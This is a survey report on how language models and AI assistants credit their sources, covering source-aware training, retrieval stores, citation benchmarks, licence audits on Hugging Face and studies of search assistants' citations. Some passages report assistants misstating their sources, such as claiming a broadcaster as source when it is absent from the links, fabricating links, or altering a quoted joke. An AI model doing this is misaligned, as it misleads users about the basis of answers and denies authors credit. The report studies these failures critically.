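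## Experiments with models that name their sources

A system could keep the link between an answer and its sources from the start, so that nobody has to reconstruct it after training. Researchers have taught models the names of their training documents, kept licensed text in a searchable store instead of the weights, and had models answer from documents retrieved for each question. Most of this work aims to produce citations that support an answer, and these do not include the licence or a note of changes.

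### Learning the names of documents

Models without special training are bad at citing from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which chatbots invented up to 91 percent of their references.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a small model to cite the documents it learned from. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four fictional people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document had an identifier built from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained the model further on these documents with the identifiers inserted, then on sample questions whose answers ended with the right identifier. The sample questions covered only half the documents, and the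 test used the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but could rarely cite their source. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it had linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to each fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 percent of those answers. But the repetition made the training text about 80 percent longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary writing.

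The model could also name a document with a single identifier if it first recited the rest of the document. That would be awkward for licensed text, because a recitation shown to the user is a copy that may need credit.

These documents were much tidier than the web, since each fact appeared in only one of them. Huang and colleagues moved to real text, with 392 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and a set of fictional articles that the model could not have seen before. They used titles as identifiers, but adding the title at the end of each document hardly worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4 percent of the citations from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights named the right paper.

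The improved method, active indexing, adds training material written by other language models. Some of it is questions that name a document and ask about its contents, and the rest is answers that combine facts from several documents and cite a title for each fact. This trains the model to go from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title. The added material totals 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as much as the original text. When the model cites a source in an answer, the software allows only titles that exist in the collection.

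The table shows the percentage of correct citations, first with titles merely added to the documents and then with active indexing.

| Model | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Fictional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.1 → 30.9 | 8.9 → 29.3 | 2.4 → 32.6 | 2.4 → 24.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.1 → 40.9 | 9.3 → 33.2 | 2.3 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 → 31.7 | 9.3 → 30.7 | 3.6 → 39.3 | 1.9 → 36.2 |

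For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if another model judged that the cited document supported the statement. For the other two collections, the citation had to name the document the question was based on. GPT-4.1, which had no such training and could write any title, scored 23 percent on Wikipedia and zero on Common Crawl and the scientific papers. Wikipedia is easier because an article's title is usually the name of its subject.

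Active indexing was a large improvement, but most citations were still wrong. One model sensibly explained why online communities decline as they grow, but cited an article about the far right in Canada three times. An error like that leaves the real author without credit and links another author to a claim they didn't make.

In a separate test that comes closer to what a licence requires, Huang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen model part of a fictional article and asked for the title. With active indexing, its first answer was right 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent when the titles had only been added to the training text. Its accuracy with active indexing fell to 54.2 percent when it had to name the source of its own answer to a question. Copied wording may therefore be easier to credit than a restated fact, which suits open licences well. But a text index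 like OLMoTrace's could find a copied passage without this training.

As tested, the method cites a supporting document only by its title. A program could add the author, link and licence for each title, and could compare the answer with the stored document to see what had changed. The developer would need better records for this than Huang and colleagues kept. They had a language model write new titles for web pages with missing or duplicate titles, so a reader might search for a title that exists only in the researchers' files. They also merged near-identical documents, which on the open web could mean keeping a copy and discarding the original.

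Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tried broader labels in *DebugLM*, training two 8-billion-weight models to name the dataset behind an answer when the developer adds a special marker to the prompt. The models named the correct dataset, out of five, about 96 percent of the time. A separate small classifier scored about 98 percent, which suggests that the datasets were easy to tell apart. Mo and colleagues decided against labelling individual texts because of the computation required and because a model's behaviour usually reflects many examples together. A dataset label could show that an answer resembles Wikipedia, but crediting an editor whose paragraph the model reproduced would require a link to the article.

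### Keeping licensed text in a store

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on text they considered legally safe and put other text in a searchable store that the model uses only when it writes. The stored text never enters the weights, so nobody has to trace it from them.

The SILO researchers collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain text, permissively licensed code and text under attribution licences. They left the last group, which includes Wikipedia, out of their main experiments because they did not know what attribution would mean for a language model. One interpretation they mention would require every output to come with a complete list of the sources that contributed most to it. They still trained on code under the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, although they thought it debatable whether the licence text must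 accompany code used as training data. The model's weights may therefore still have carried attribution conditions.

To build the store, a program goes through each text token by token and saves each token with a list of numbers that represents the words before it. When the model writes, the program converts the model's text so far into numbers in the same way and looks for the most similar entries. The tokens saved in those entries become more probable. In one example, the model had to continue the phrase "a mass breakout from" in a sentence from a Harry Potter novel. The closest entry came from an earlier novel, where a character describes being sent to Azkaban, the wizards' prison, so "Azkaban" became more likely.

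Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, which includes a lot of copyrighted text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also tested a simpler use of the store, in which a program finds the best-matching passage and adds it to the model's prompt.

| Test text | SILO alone | With similar entries | With a passage in the prompt | Pythia |
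|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight collections | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

On average, the search for similar entries closed 91 percent of the gap with Pythia, while adding a passage to the prompt closed only 27 percent. The 27 percent figure is probably a poor guide to current assistants, whose much larger models make better use of the text in their prompts. The 91 percent figure somewhat overstates the benefit of searching, because each store contained the same kind of text as the test, such as news for the news test, and Pythia also improved when the researchers gave it a store. Searching for similar entries also made the model considerably slower.

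The store closed only about half the gap on Wikipedia, the result that matters most for open licences. When Min and colleagues trained another version directly on text under attribution licences, its perplexity on Wikipedia fell to 11.3 without any store. Size may explain part of the difference, since each store held at most a billion tokens and the training set had 37 billion from Wikipedia. Still, a developer who keeps Wikipedia out of the weights to avoid the attribution problem should expect a weaker model.

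In return, the developer can meet some duties that are very hard to meet for text trained into a model's weights. The store can keep an author's name, link and licence beside each text. The developer can delete the name if an author asks not to be named, or the text if its licence ends after a violation. Min and colleagues tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter books. SILO's average perplexity on a book was 12.9 when the other six were in the store and 16.5 when they were removed, close to the 17.4 it scored with no store.

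Choosing whom to credit is harder than keeping the names. For each token, the store may hold many similar entries from different works, and most of them contribute nothing that copyright protects. Using the single word "Azkaban", for example, does not require licence credit to J.K. Rowling. If the model recited a whole paragraph from the store, however, consecutive tokens should match the same document, and a program could use that pattern to add the author and licence. Min and colleagues illustrated attribution with individual examples but did not measure how often it would identify the right work. They also acknowledge that the store does not stop the model from copying text, and that a developer may still need permission where credit is not enough.

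Since 2023, developers have taken the idea in different directions. The builders of the Common Pile included text under attribution licences in their training data. This gives a model more to learn from but again raises the question of how to give credit for the weights. *FlexOlmo* (2025) divides the weights into modules trained on separate datasets, so a developer can leave out a module without retraining the rest, but training still blends the individual texts within each module. *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, sets out a more ambitious plan to give data owners control over how AI systems use their data. OpenMined wants systems to query data where its owner keeps it instead of copying everything into one place. Commercial assistants mostly use the simpler method of adding retrieved text to the prompt.

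### Citing and quoting retrieved documents

In Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined describe two systems that handle quotations differently. Anthropic's Claude divides retrieved documents into chunks and gives each chunk an identifier. When a chunk supports a claim in the answer, Claude can cite its identifier, which the software turns into a footnote with a link. An optional feature called Citations makes Claude cite chunks more consistently and copies the cited passage from the document into the output.

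The Pleias-RAG models, from a company that trains small open models on public-domain and openly licensed text, generate quotations themselves in the same pass as the answer. They can therefore quote any part of a document, regardless of where a chunk begins or ends, but the system cannot fully guarantee that the quotations are accurate.

Copying a licensed passage directly into the answer is safer than having the model reproduce it. If a model drops an adjective from a CC BY sentence and puts the result in quotation marks, the quotation hides a change that the licence requires the company to indicate. Software can catch such changes by searching the retrieved page for the quoted words, which is far easier than searching a model's training data. Neither direct copying nor this check covers the rest of the answer, where the model may closely paraphrase the same page without marking it as a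 quotation.

Both systems can supply a link to the source. According to Hardinges and Bejan, systems that cite retrieved sources often omit the title, author, source or licence, all of which Creative Commons recommends including. A page may well state all four, but a chunk from the middle of an article usually contains neither the byline nor the licence notice, so the software would have to save them before dividing the page. Wikipedia is an easier case. An exact quotation with a link to the article and a linked licence notice would come very close to the full credit the licence requires, and an assistant could show these with current technology.

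Researchers are also training models to cite in more detail. *GenProve* (2026) presents a method that labels each sentence of an answer with the source sentences that support it and the type of relation between them. Labels like these could help with licence compliance if they reliably distinguished copied wording from restated facts. *C²-Cite* (2026) also trains a model to cite while it writes. It contrasts this with using the model's internal signals to add citations afterwards, which works with models that haven't been trained to cite but takes more computation.

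Finding the right source is still difficult. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, hid a citation in each and asked models to find the cited paper. A model had five actions to search Semantic Scholar (an index of research papers), inspect the results and choose one. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on 350 passages, letting it make eight attempts at each and rewarding those that ended with the right paper. They then tested it on 299 passages from papers published in 2025.

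| System | Missing papers found |
|---|---|
| Top result of a simple keyword search | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% |
| AttriCite (Qwen3-4B after training) | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

A small amount of training therefore brought a small open model close to GPT-5.4-mini. The test did not include the strongest current models, which may do better. But Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a search using the passage's own words could find the missing paper, so the task is probably harder in practice. The models could choose only papers that their searches had returned, which prevents invented references but not wrong ones.

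AttriCite finds the paper that a scientist chose to cite, and the index can supply its title and authors. Academics care about this kind of credit, but it differs from licence credit. Scientists often cite a paper for an idea they express entirely in their own words, and no open licence requires credit for that. If a model had copied the passage, the paper it copied from might not be the one cited there.

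Many other citation benchmarks only check whether a source supports a claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research agents, which search the web and pass notes to one another before writing a report. Where the notes have no references beside individual sentences, it attributes each sentence to every source attached to the note. This avoids wrongly accusing an agent of a citation error, but used as licence credit, it would name many authors whose words do not appear. For extracts copied from a web page, the evaluation checks whether the exact words are on the page, which is much closer to what an attribution condition requires.

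### What retrieval leaves uncredited

Suppose an assistant retrieves a newspaper article about a river that changed course. It takes the date and cause from the article, then adds a comparison that the model memorised from Wikipedia in training. The footnote links only to the newspaper, so Wikipedia's editors get no credit, although theirs is the only text used that might require it under a licence. The software keeps a list of the pages it fetched but has no list of sources for what the model reproduces from training. Creative Commons acknowledged this gap in its March 2026 brief.

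Khalifa and colleagues point out that retrieval does not guarantee that a model relies on the text it receives. If the model already knew the date, it might have given the same answer without the article. Researchers can test this by removing a retrieved passage and running the model again, which takes much less computation than retraining. Hardinges and Bejan warn that checking every passage could still take hundreds of runs for one answer. They describe ContextCite, a tool that runs the model with random selections of the sources and uses the results to predict how much each one affects the answer.

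*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and reliably predicts whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from the weights. A company could use it to detect that the river comparison did not come from the newspaper, but would still need to search the training data for matching text to identify Wikipedia as the source.

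*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that many parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contribute to whether it cites a document in its prompt. The researchers did not test whether the same parts produce the model's answers, so it remains unclear how closely its citations reflect the way it reached those answers.

A developer can reduce the problem by having the model use only what it retrieves, as Pleias designed its RAG models to do. The model still generates the wording between quotations from its weights. Because Pleias trains partly on openly licensed text, a memorised phrase in that wording could itself require credit. Huang and colleagues combined retrieval with citations from memory. The combined system generally did best, and memory helped most when the search returned poor results. But titles recalled from memory would be no more reliable as licence credit than they were without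 retrieval.

### The case that missing credit is a choice

Hardinges and Bejan argue that AI systems can credit the sources they use, though "not perfectly, and not always". They say this is good enough that developers should stop treating missing credit as an inevitable result of the technology. Their main evidence is the shift from models that answered only from their weights to systems that retrieve documents. They also expect methods for tracing training data to improve.

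They also see outside pressure growing. Buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly want records of what an answer was based on. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator required Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, although the EU's template lets them withhold some details as trade secrets. Such summaries may name only the largest datasets, so individual authors will rarely be able to use them to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

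Hardinges and Bejan concede that a system may list one source after using several. They also concede that influence estimates are unreliable for large models, and that the training examples those estimates identify probably have no author's name attached. They hope that developers will choose training data more carefully and give each text a lasting identifier.

Hardinges and Bejan's argument is convincing for retrieved documents but much weaker for what a model learned in training. *Cite Pretrain* suggests that even a model trained to remember its sources will often name the wrong one. Hardinges and Bejan also say they do not mean attribution in the legal sense. A system could satisfy their broader definition with a link and still leave out the licence notice that CC BY requires.

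They add that credit alone will not sustain open sharing. Even if a model links to an author's work clearly and accurately, readers who have their answer may never click the link, and the author may lose the visitors who paid for the work.

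## Audits of credit in datasets, published models and AI assistants

Many of the steps in giving credit require no new research. Someone who republishes a dataset or a model can copy over the licence and the author's notice, and an assistant that searches the web already has the address of every page it fetched. Several audits have checked how often programmers and AI companies take these steps.

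### Licence texts and notices on Hugging Face

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications that use those models. They began with all 1.9 million models that were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in August 2025. They kept models with at least one like, added the models those were built on, and dropped any with no known training dataset. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that load the remaining models, leaving out programs with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The final sample has 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, which form 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

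The main test used the 28,724 chains whose dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-clause. Jewitt and colleagues counted an item as compliant if its files included at least 90 percent of the licence's text and at least one copyright notice.

| | Number tested | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
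| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both: three from Intel, three from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Microsoft. Google's BERT model comes with the Apache licence text but no notice saying who owns the copyright.

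Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the difference between models and applications comes from the design of Hugging Face and GitHub. GitHub's users expect to find a LICENSE file in every project. On Hugging Face, people usually put the licence's name in the settings at the top of the model's description, and the site doesn't require them to add the licence's text.

Publishing an item that fails this test is not necessarily unlawful. A licence binds people who copy a work, not its owner, so Anthropic breaks no licence by publishing its own hh-rlhf dataset with an MIT label and no licence text. Jewitt and colleagues argue that people who reuse such an item may not have valid permission. That may be too pessimistic, since a court could decide that the label alone shows which terms the owner offered.

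A missing copyright notice is a bigger problem for attribution than missing licence text. In the sample, 907 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text-comparison model that has an Apache label but neither the licence text nor a copyright notice. Their programmers can download the standard Apache text elsewhere but would have to guess whose name belongs in the notice.

The audit probably missed some notices because it opened only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README. When Jewitt and colleagues compared this method with full scans of 1,089 projects, it had missed every licence in 6.4 percent of them, far too few to explain the results. More importantly, they excluded Creative Commons licences, so the audit does not measure credit for CC BY articles or Wikipedia. The audited models are also unusually well documented. Only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face name a training dataset,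 and for the rest an outsider cannot tell which notices to look for.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an earlier audit, checked whether licence labels were right. It examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 collections, and legal and AI experts helped trace each dataset's sources and licence. According to Jewitt and colleagues' summary, many datasets had no clear licence documentation, and hosting sites labelled some more permissively than their creators had intended. The 2023 and 2026 audits measured different things, so they do not show whether licensing practice improved between them. The label a programmer relies on may be wrong, and even if it is right, there may be no notice to pass on.

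*The Data Provenance Initiative* also produced a tool that automatically summarizes the sources and licences behind a collection. Once someone has recorded this information, producing a list of credits takes very little work.

### Notices that nobody copied

Jewitt and colleagues then took the few datasets and models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice, and checked whether the notice appeared in the models and applications that used them. They ignored punctuation, spacing and capital letters, so a formatting change would not count as a missing notice.

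| Where the notice should have gone | Cases checked | Notice kept |
|---|---|---|
| From a dataset to a model | 58 | 27.6% |
| From a model to an application | 2,104 | 5.8% |
| From a dataset and a model to the same application (both notices) | 27 | 44.4% |

Each of these notices was in a public file that the next developer could have copied, so the difficulty of tracing a model's sources doesn't excuse developers who left one out. The last row shows that developers can keep both notices, although 27 applications are too few to say how common this is.

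The audit's figures count missing notices, which are not always licence breaches. A model needs its training dataset's notice only if the weights contain some of the dataset's protected text, and many applications may not need the model's notice either. The audit found these applications by looking for code that loads a model. Such code often contains just the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs, so the programmer has not published a copy of the model. Leaving out the notice is a much clearer breach when the application includes the weights, but the audit counts both kinds of application together.

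### Pages that an assistant finds but does not cite

Assistants that search the web leave a different kind of evidence, because their logs list the pages they found. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these logs with the links in 13,929 answers by 11 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers date from March and April 2025 and came from LMArena, a site where people put a question to two models and compare the results. The researchers ignored citation numbers that led nowhere and links to pages missing from the log.

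About 30 percent of the answers cited nothing. The rate was 92 percent for Google's Gemini models, 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 11 percent for Perplexity's Sonar models.

Of the 4,170 answers without citations, 2,179 had no pages listed in the log, so the model had apparently answered from its weights and had nothing to link to. In the other 1,991, the system had found pages but cited none of them. Gemini produced 1,381 of those, and GPT-4o produced 67.

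GPT-4o's low number may be misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs list only the pages the model cites, because 7 percent of the model's links led to pages that were not in the log. A company can therefore look better in this kind of audit by disclosing less. Sonar, whose logs were fuller, typically found ten pages and cited five.

Since two models answered each question, Strauss and colleagues also calculated how many more links a model gave than its rival for each extra page it found. The result ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and Perplexity's models covered almost all of that range. This is good evidence that a company can give more links with technology it already has.

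The study did not check whether the links were accurate, so more links do not necessarily mean better credit. It also assumed that every page in the log was relevant to the answer. Some answers needed no source. Forty percent of answers to questions about games and creative writing had no citation, but a made-up bedtime story, for example, may not need one. The researchers tested the models through APIs, so the companies' own apps may have shown more links.

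A more recent study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used conversations from the apps themselves. The researchers collected ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek histories donated by 613 people, which contained 171,264 conversations. They split answers into individual claims and had a language model check which of the retrieved pages supported each claim. Human reviewers agreed with the model's judgements 93 percent of the time.

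Across the donated conversations and a controlled test on 1,000 prompts, between 14 and 53 percent of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in pages that the assistant retrieved but did not cite. This measure comes closer to showing uncredited use than a count of links does. However, a model may have learned a fact in training that also appears on a page it retrieved, and licences do not require credit for facts.

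At least 15 to 20 percent of the claims had no support in any page the assistant had found. Amani and colleagues think these claims probably came from the model's weights, so showing users more of the search results would not reveal the claims' sources.

### Links that credit the wrong source

To find out whether an assistant's links are right, someone has to open them. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked the links in 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025, and told the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. The questions were asked in 14 languages.

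The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers. These included links to pages that did not support the claim, made-up links and answers with no sources. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been reacting to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster, so the rate could be lower for ordinary questions.

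When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the assistant quoted a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news. It changed the joke's wording and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. If the programme had been under CC BY, the undisclosed change and the wrong link would have been faults in the attribution, even though the answer named the broadcaster.

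Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 test of eight AI search tools, found fabricated links and links to copies of articles instead of the originals. A link to a copy can support a claim, but it sends readers to a site that reposted the article. This is a particular risk for openly licensed text.

Assistants had improved somewhat by mid-2025. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent in the second. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, so they remain its main evidence on sourcing.

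### Newer assistants, with and without search

Answers without any link seem less common in other researchers' tests of more recent models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and found that relatively few had no citations. Some of the apparent progress since 2025 may come from the prompts, since the researchers in the first study told the models to cite their sources.

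Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, measured how much difference such instructions make. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 140 recent articles from Canadian news outlets, with web search on. When they asked just about the topic, 52 percent of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the share of answers that named it ranged from 74 percent (Grok) to 97 percent (Claude).

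Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice. They are probably right, but their best result makes the task look easier than it is. In that test, the question already contained the outlet's name, so the model only had to repeat it. To credit an author properly, an assistant has to find the name on the page.

In the same audit, an AI reviewer classed 1.6 percent of the 560 answers to plain topic questions as word-for-word reproduction and 7.9 percent as close paraphrase. Another 57 percent covered some of the article's own reporting in different words. If the articles had been under CC BY, perhaps one answer in ten would have repeated enough of their expression to raise the question of credit. This estimate applies only to news, where much of what readers want is facts, and it depends on what the reviewer counted as close paraphrase.

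Bridgman and Owen asked AI models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with search turned off. For stories published before a model's training data ended, 74 percent of the answers showed at least some knowledge of the event, and 92 percent of those gave no source. Accuracy dropped sharply for later stories, which suggests that the models had learned the earlier ones in training.

The design of the product is not solely to blame for this second result. Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model learned about an event from a newspaper, a news agency or Wikipedia. A company that told the model to name an outlet anyway would get more names, but many would be guesses.

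### How often assistants credit Wikipedia

Most of these studies concern news, which is rarely under an open licence. There is little evidence on Wikipedia, and most of it is counts of links. Radio-Canada, one of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study, found that 58 percent of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited were Wikipedia pages. That share may not be typical, because Radio-Canada and other Canadian news organisations are suing OpenAI, and the study suggests that ChatGPT may have relied on Wikipedia because of the lawsuit.

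Much larger counts give very different results. *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?*, by Limy, a company that sells data on AI search, puts Wikipedia's share of all citations across five AI search products at 0.39 percent. The monthly share fell from 0.52 to 0.27 percent between March and April 2026 and did not recover. For OpenAI, it fell from 5.32 percent at the start of the period to 0.29 percent at the end. Limy collects its data from 977 customer accounts, so the questions probably lean towards products and brands, for which an encyclopedia is seldom the best source.

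A falling share of links does not show that Wikipedia's editors lost credit they were owed. ChatGPT may have stopped fetching Wikipedia pages for these questions, kept using them but linked to other sites, or answered more often from its weights. A count of links also cannot identify which answers repeated the editors' wording, and only those answers would need credit under the licence.

None of these studies checked whether an answer that copied Wikipedia's text linked to the article and stated the licence. A researcher with the right logs could test this without much difficulty by selecting answers for which the assistant had fetched a Wikipedia page, searching them for wording from that page, and looking for the link and the licence notice. Amani and colleagues have logs that record both the pages and the answers. They cannot release the donated conversations for privacy reasons, but they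 have published their analysis code, which an AI company could adapt to run the test on its own data.

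## How developers and licence stewards have tried to give credit

Most of the models and assistants that researchers have audited give incomplete credit or none, but a few developers have planned their training data around open licences. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes a collection of company filings, government documents and legal texts that excludes all ShareAlike text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection for a Dutch model that also excludes ShareAlike text. The Common Pile, assembled by Kandpal and colleagues, and the collection described in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) both include it. BigCode, an open research project, released the code model StarCoder in 2023 with a search tool for the model's training data (*The BigCode Project Governance Card*, 2023).

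| Project | Training data | Licences accepted, besides public-domain text | Record of sources | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | About 1.35 trillion tokens | Public terms for company filings; a few attribution-only terms | Source, licence and original file for each document | Weaker than the Common Pile in a general test |
| GPT-NL | About 520 billion tokens, 36 billion of them Dutch | CC BY, Apache, MIT, BSD | Documentation for each collection | Little recent knowledge without extra text |
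| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | CC BY, CC BY-SA, open software licences | Licence information with the texts | Similar to older models with equal training |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | CC BY, CC BY-SA, permissive software licences | Address and licence for most documents | Mixed results for small models |
| StarCoder | About 250 billion tokens | Permissive software licences | Search tool for the training data | Similar to an early Copilot model |

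### Two projects that left Wikipedia out

Bommarito and colleagues, who built KL3M, accept a document if it never had copyright (such as a US court ruling), if its copyright has ended (such as a 1910 law dictionary), or if its licence gives developers enough freedom. They accept a licence that requires attribution only if they can meet that condition at scale, for instance by crediting the European Union once for its whole official journal. A CC BY collection with thousands of separate authors would probably not qualify.

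When asked about training on Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation reportedly "explicitly rejected" the simplified approach of virtually all AI companies, because a general notice to customers would not satisfy the licence.

The full email, which mjbommar posted in the Hugging Face discussion *Clarification regarding Wiki content*, is milder. Eloísa Granado of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, wrote it in March 2024 after consulting the legal department, and warned that it was not legal advice. Granado objected that a notice to customers would not reach other people who receive the content, but also wrote that a reuser can "in theory" credit an article to Wikipedia alone, and that compliance is complex but "ultimately not-a-barrier". The email does not forbid training on Wikipedia, and the Foundation said in its 2026 court brief that training is probably fair use.

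Bommarito and colleagues had other reasons for leaving Wikipedia out. They thought ShareAlike would force developers to release the whole model under the same terms, which is true only if the model counts as an adaptation. They also doubted that anyone could trace an output to particular works without many errors. Finally, they claimed that training on Wikipedia breaches its licence even if it is fair use, but this is hard to reconcile with the clause under which the licence does not apply where a copyright exception does.

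KL3M has the best records of any of these projects. For a 1951 loggers' handbook, for example, it stores the original file, title, creator, date, subject and source address. But very little of its text is under an attribution licence. About 72 percent of its estimated tokens come from company filings with the US financial regulator. These filings remain under copyright, although Bommarito and colleagues concluded that securities law and the filing system's terms give the public enough rights to use them. Most of the rest is in the public domain.

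This approach leaves KL3M with a narrow range of subjects. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, and the model trained on Common Pile text beat the KL3M model on every benchmark. The benchmarks covered general knowledge and common sense, while KL3M is strongest in law and finance, so the result is little evidence of what Wikipedia alone would have added.

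GPT-NL's developers took the view that a model could be a derivative work, since training transforms the texts and models memorise some of them. They acknowledge that the law is unsettled but chose this cautious reading, under which a NoDerivatives licence rules out training. A ShareAlike licence would have to apply to the finished model, which they wanted to be suitable for commercial use.

Their reading creates a problem for the CC BY text they kept, because if a model is a derivative work of a CC BY paper, its publisher must credit the paper's authors. The corpus includes 48 billion tokens of English research papers from sources where CC BY is common. Leaving out ShareAlike text freed the developers from having to license the model in a particular way, but not from having to credit these scientists. They could give credit by linking to the dataset, which documents each collection, though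 this would have the same weaknesses as other dataset links.

Van Oort and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database of facts that its contributors have released for use without credit. A program turned entries such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange" into Dutch sentences, and another language model, Phi-4, reworded them to sound more natural. This is a legitimate way to avoid an attribution condition, because it uses the facts without the editors' wording. It also loses the editors' explanations. Wikidata might supply the date a river changed course, but not an editor's comparison that helps readers picture it. The developers concede that the reworded sentences were still worse than human writing.

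Being strict about licences also left the developers with very little web text. They began with 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages that appeared to carry a Creative Commons licence. They removed sites with ShareAlike or other unsuitable terms, kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand. A licence in the footer could, for example, cover only the site's icons. About 40 million tokens, or 1.5 percent, remained.

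The public corpus therefore contains little recent information. To fill the gap, the developers added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under private agreements with news publishers and other partners. A developer who avoids open licences with difficult conditions may end up negotiating for other text.

### Training on licensed text and recording its sources

Kandpal and colleagues consider attribution fairly easy when they republish a text but unsolved when a model writes an answer. They publish licence information with their dataset, the Common Pile, but leave to future research how to credit sources in the answers of Comma, the pair of models they trained on it. Like the Common Corpus team, they trained models on text under attribution licences, which the SILO researchers avoided in their main experiments.

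Kandpal and colleagues put much of their work into checking whether the person who attached a licence had the right to do so. They use the term "licence laundering" for reposting another person's work under a false open licence. A developer who trusts such a licence may credit the wrong person. To reduce this risk, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and removed fan wikis that consisted mostly of song lyrics or transcripts. They also left out OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, because its licence labels are unreliable.

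The other projects did use OpenAlex. It supplies almost a tenth of Common Corpus, and GPT-NL takes its research papers from that part of Common Corpus. These developers gained a lot of scientific text, but they must expect some of it to be labelled with the wrong licence. Readers could not detect those errors from a credit line that looked correct.

Each Common Corpus record has a "creator" field, but Langlais and colleagues define it as the institution that published, collected or curated the document. A record for a CC BY paper can therefore give the title, licence and web address without naming the scientist who wrote it. A link to the paper may be enough under the licence, but the credit disappears if the link breaks.

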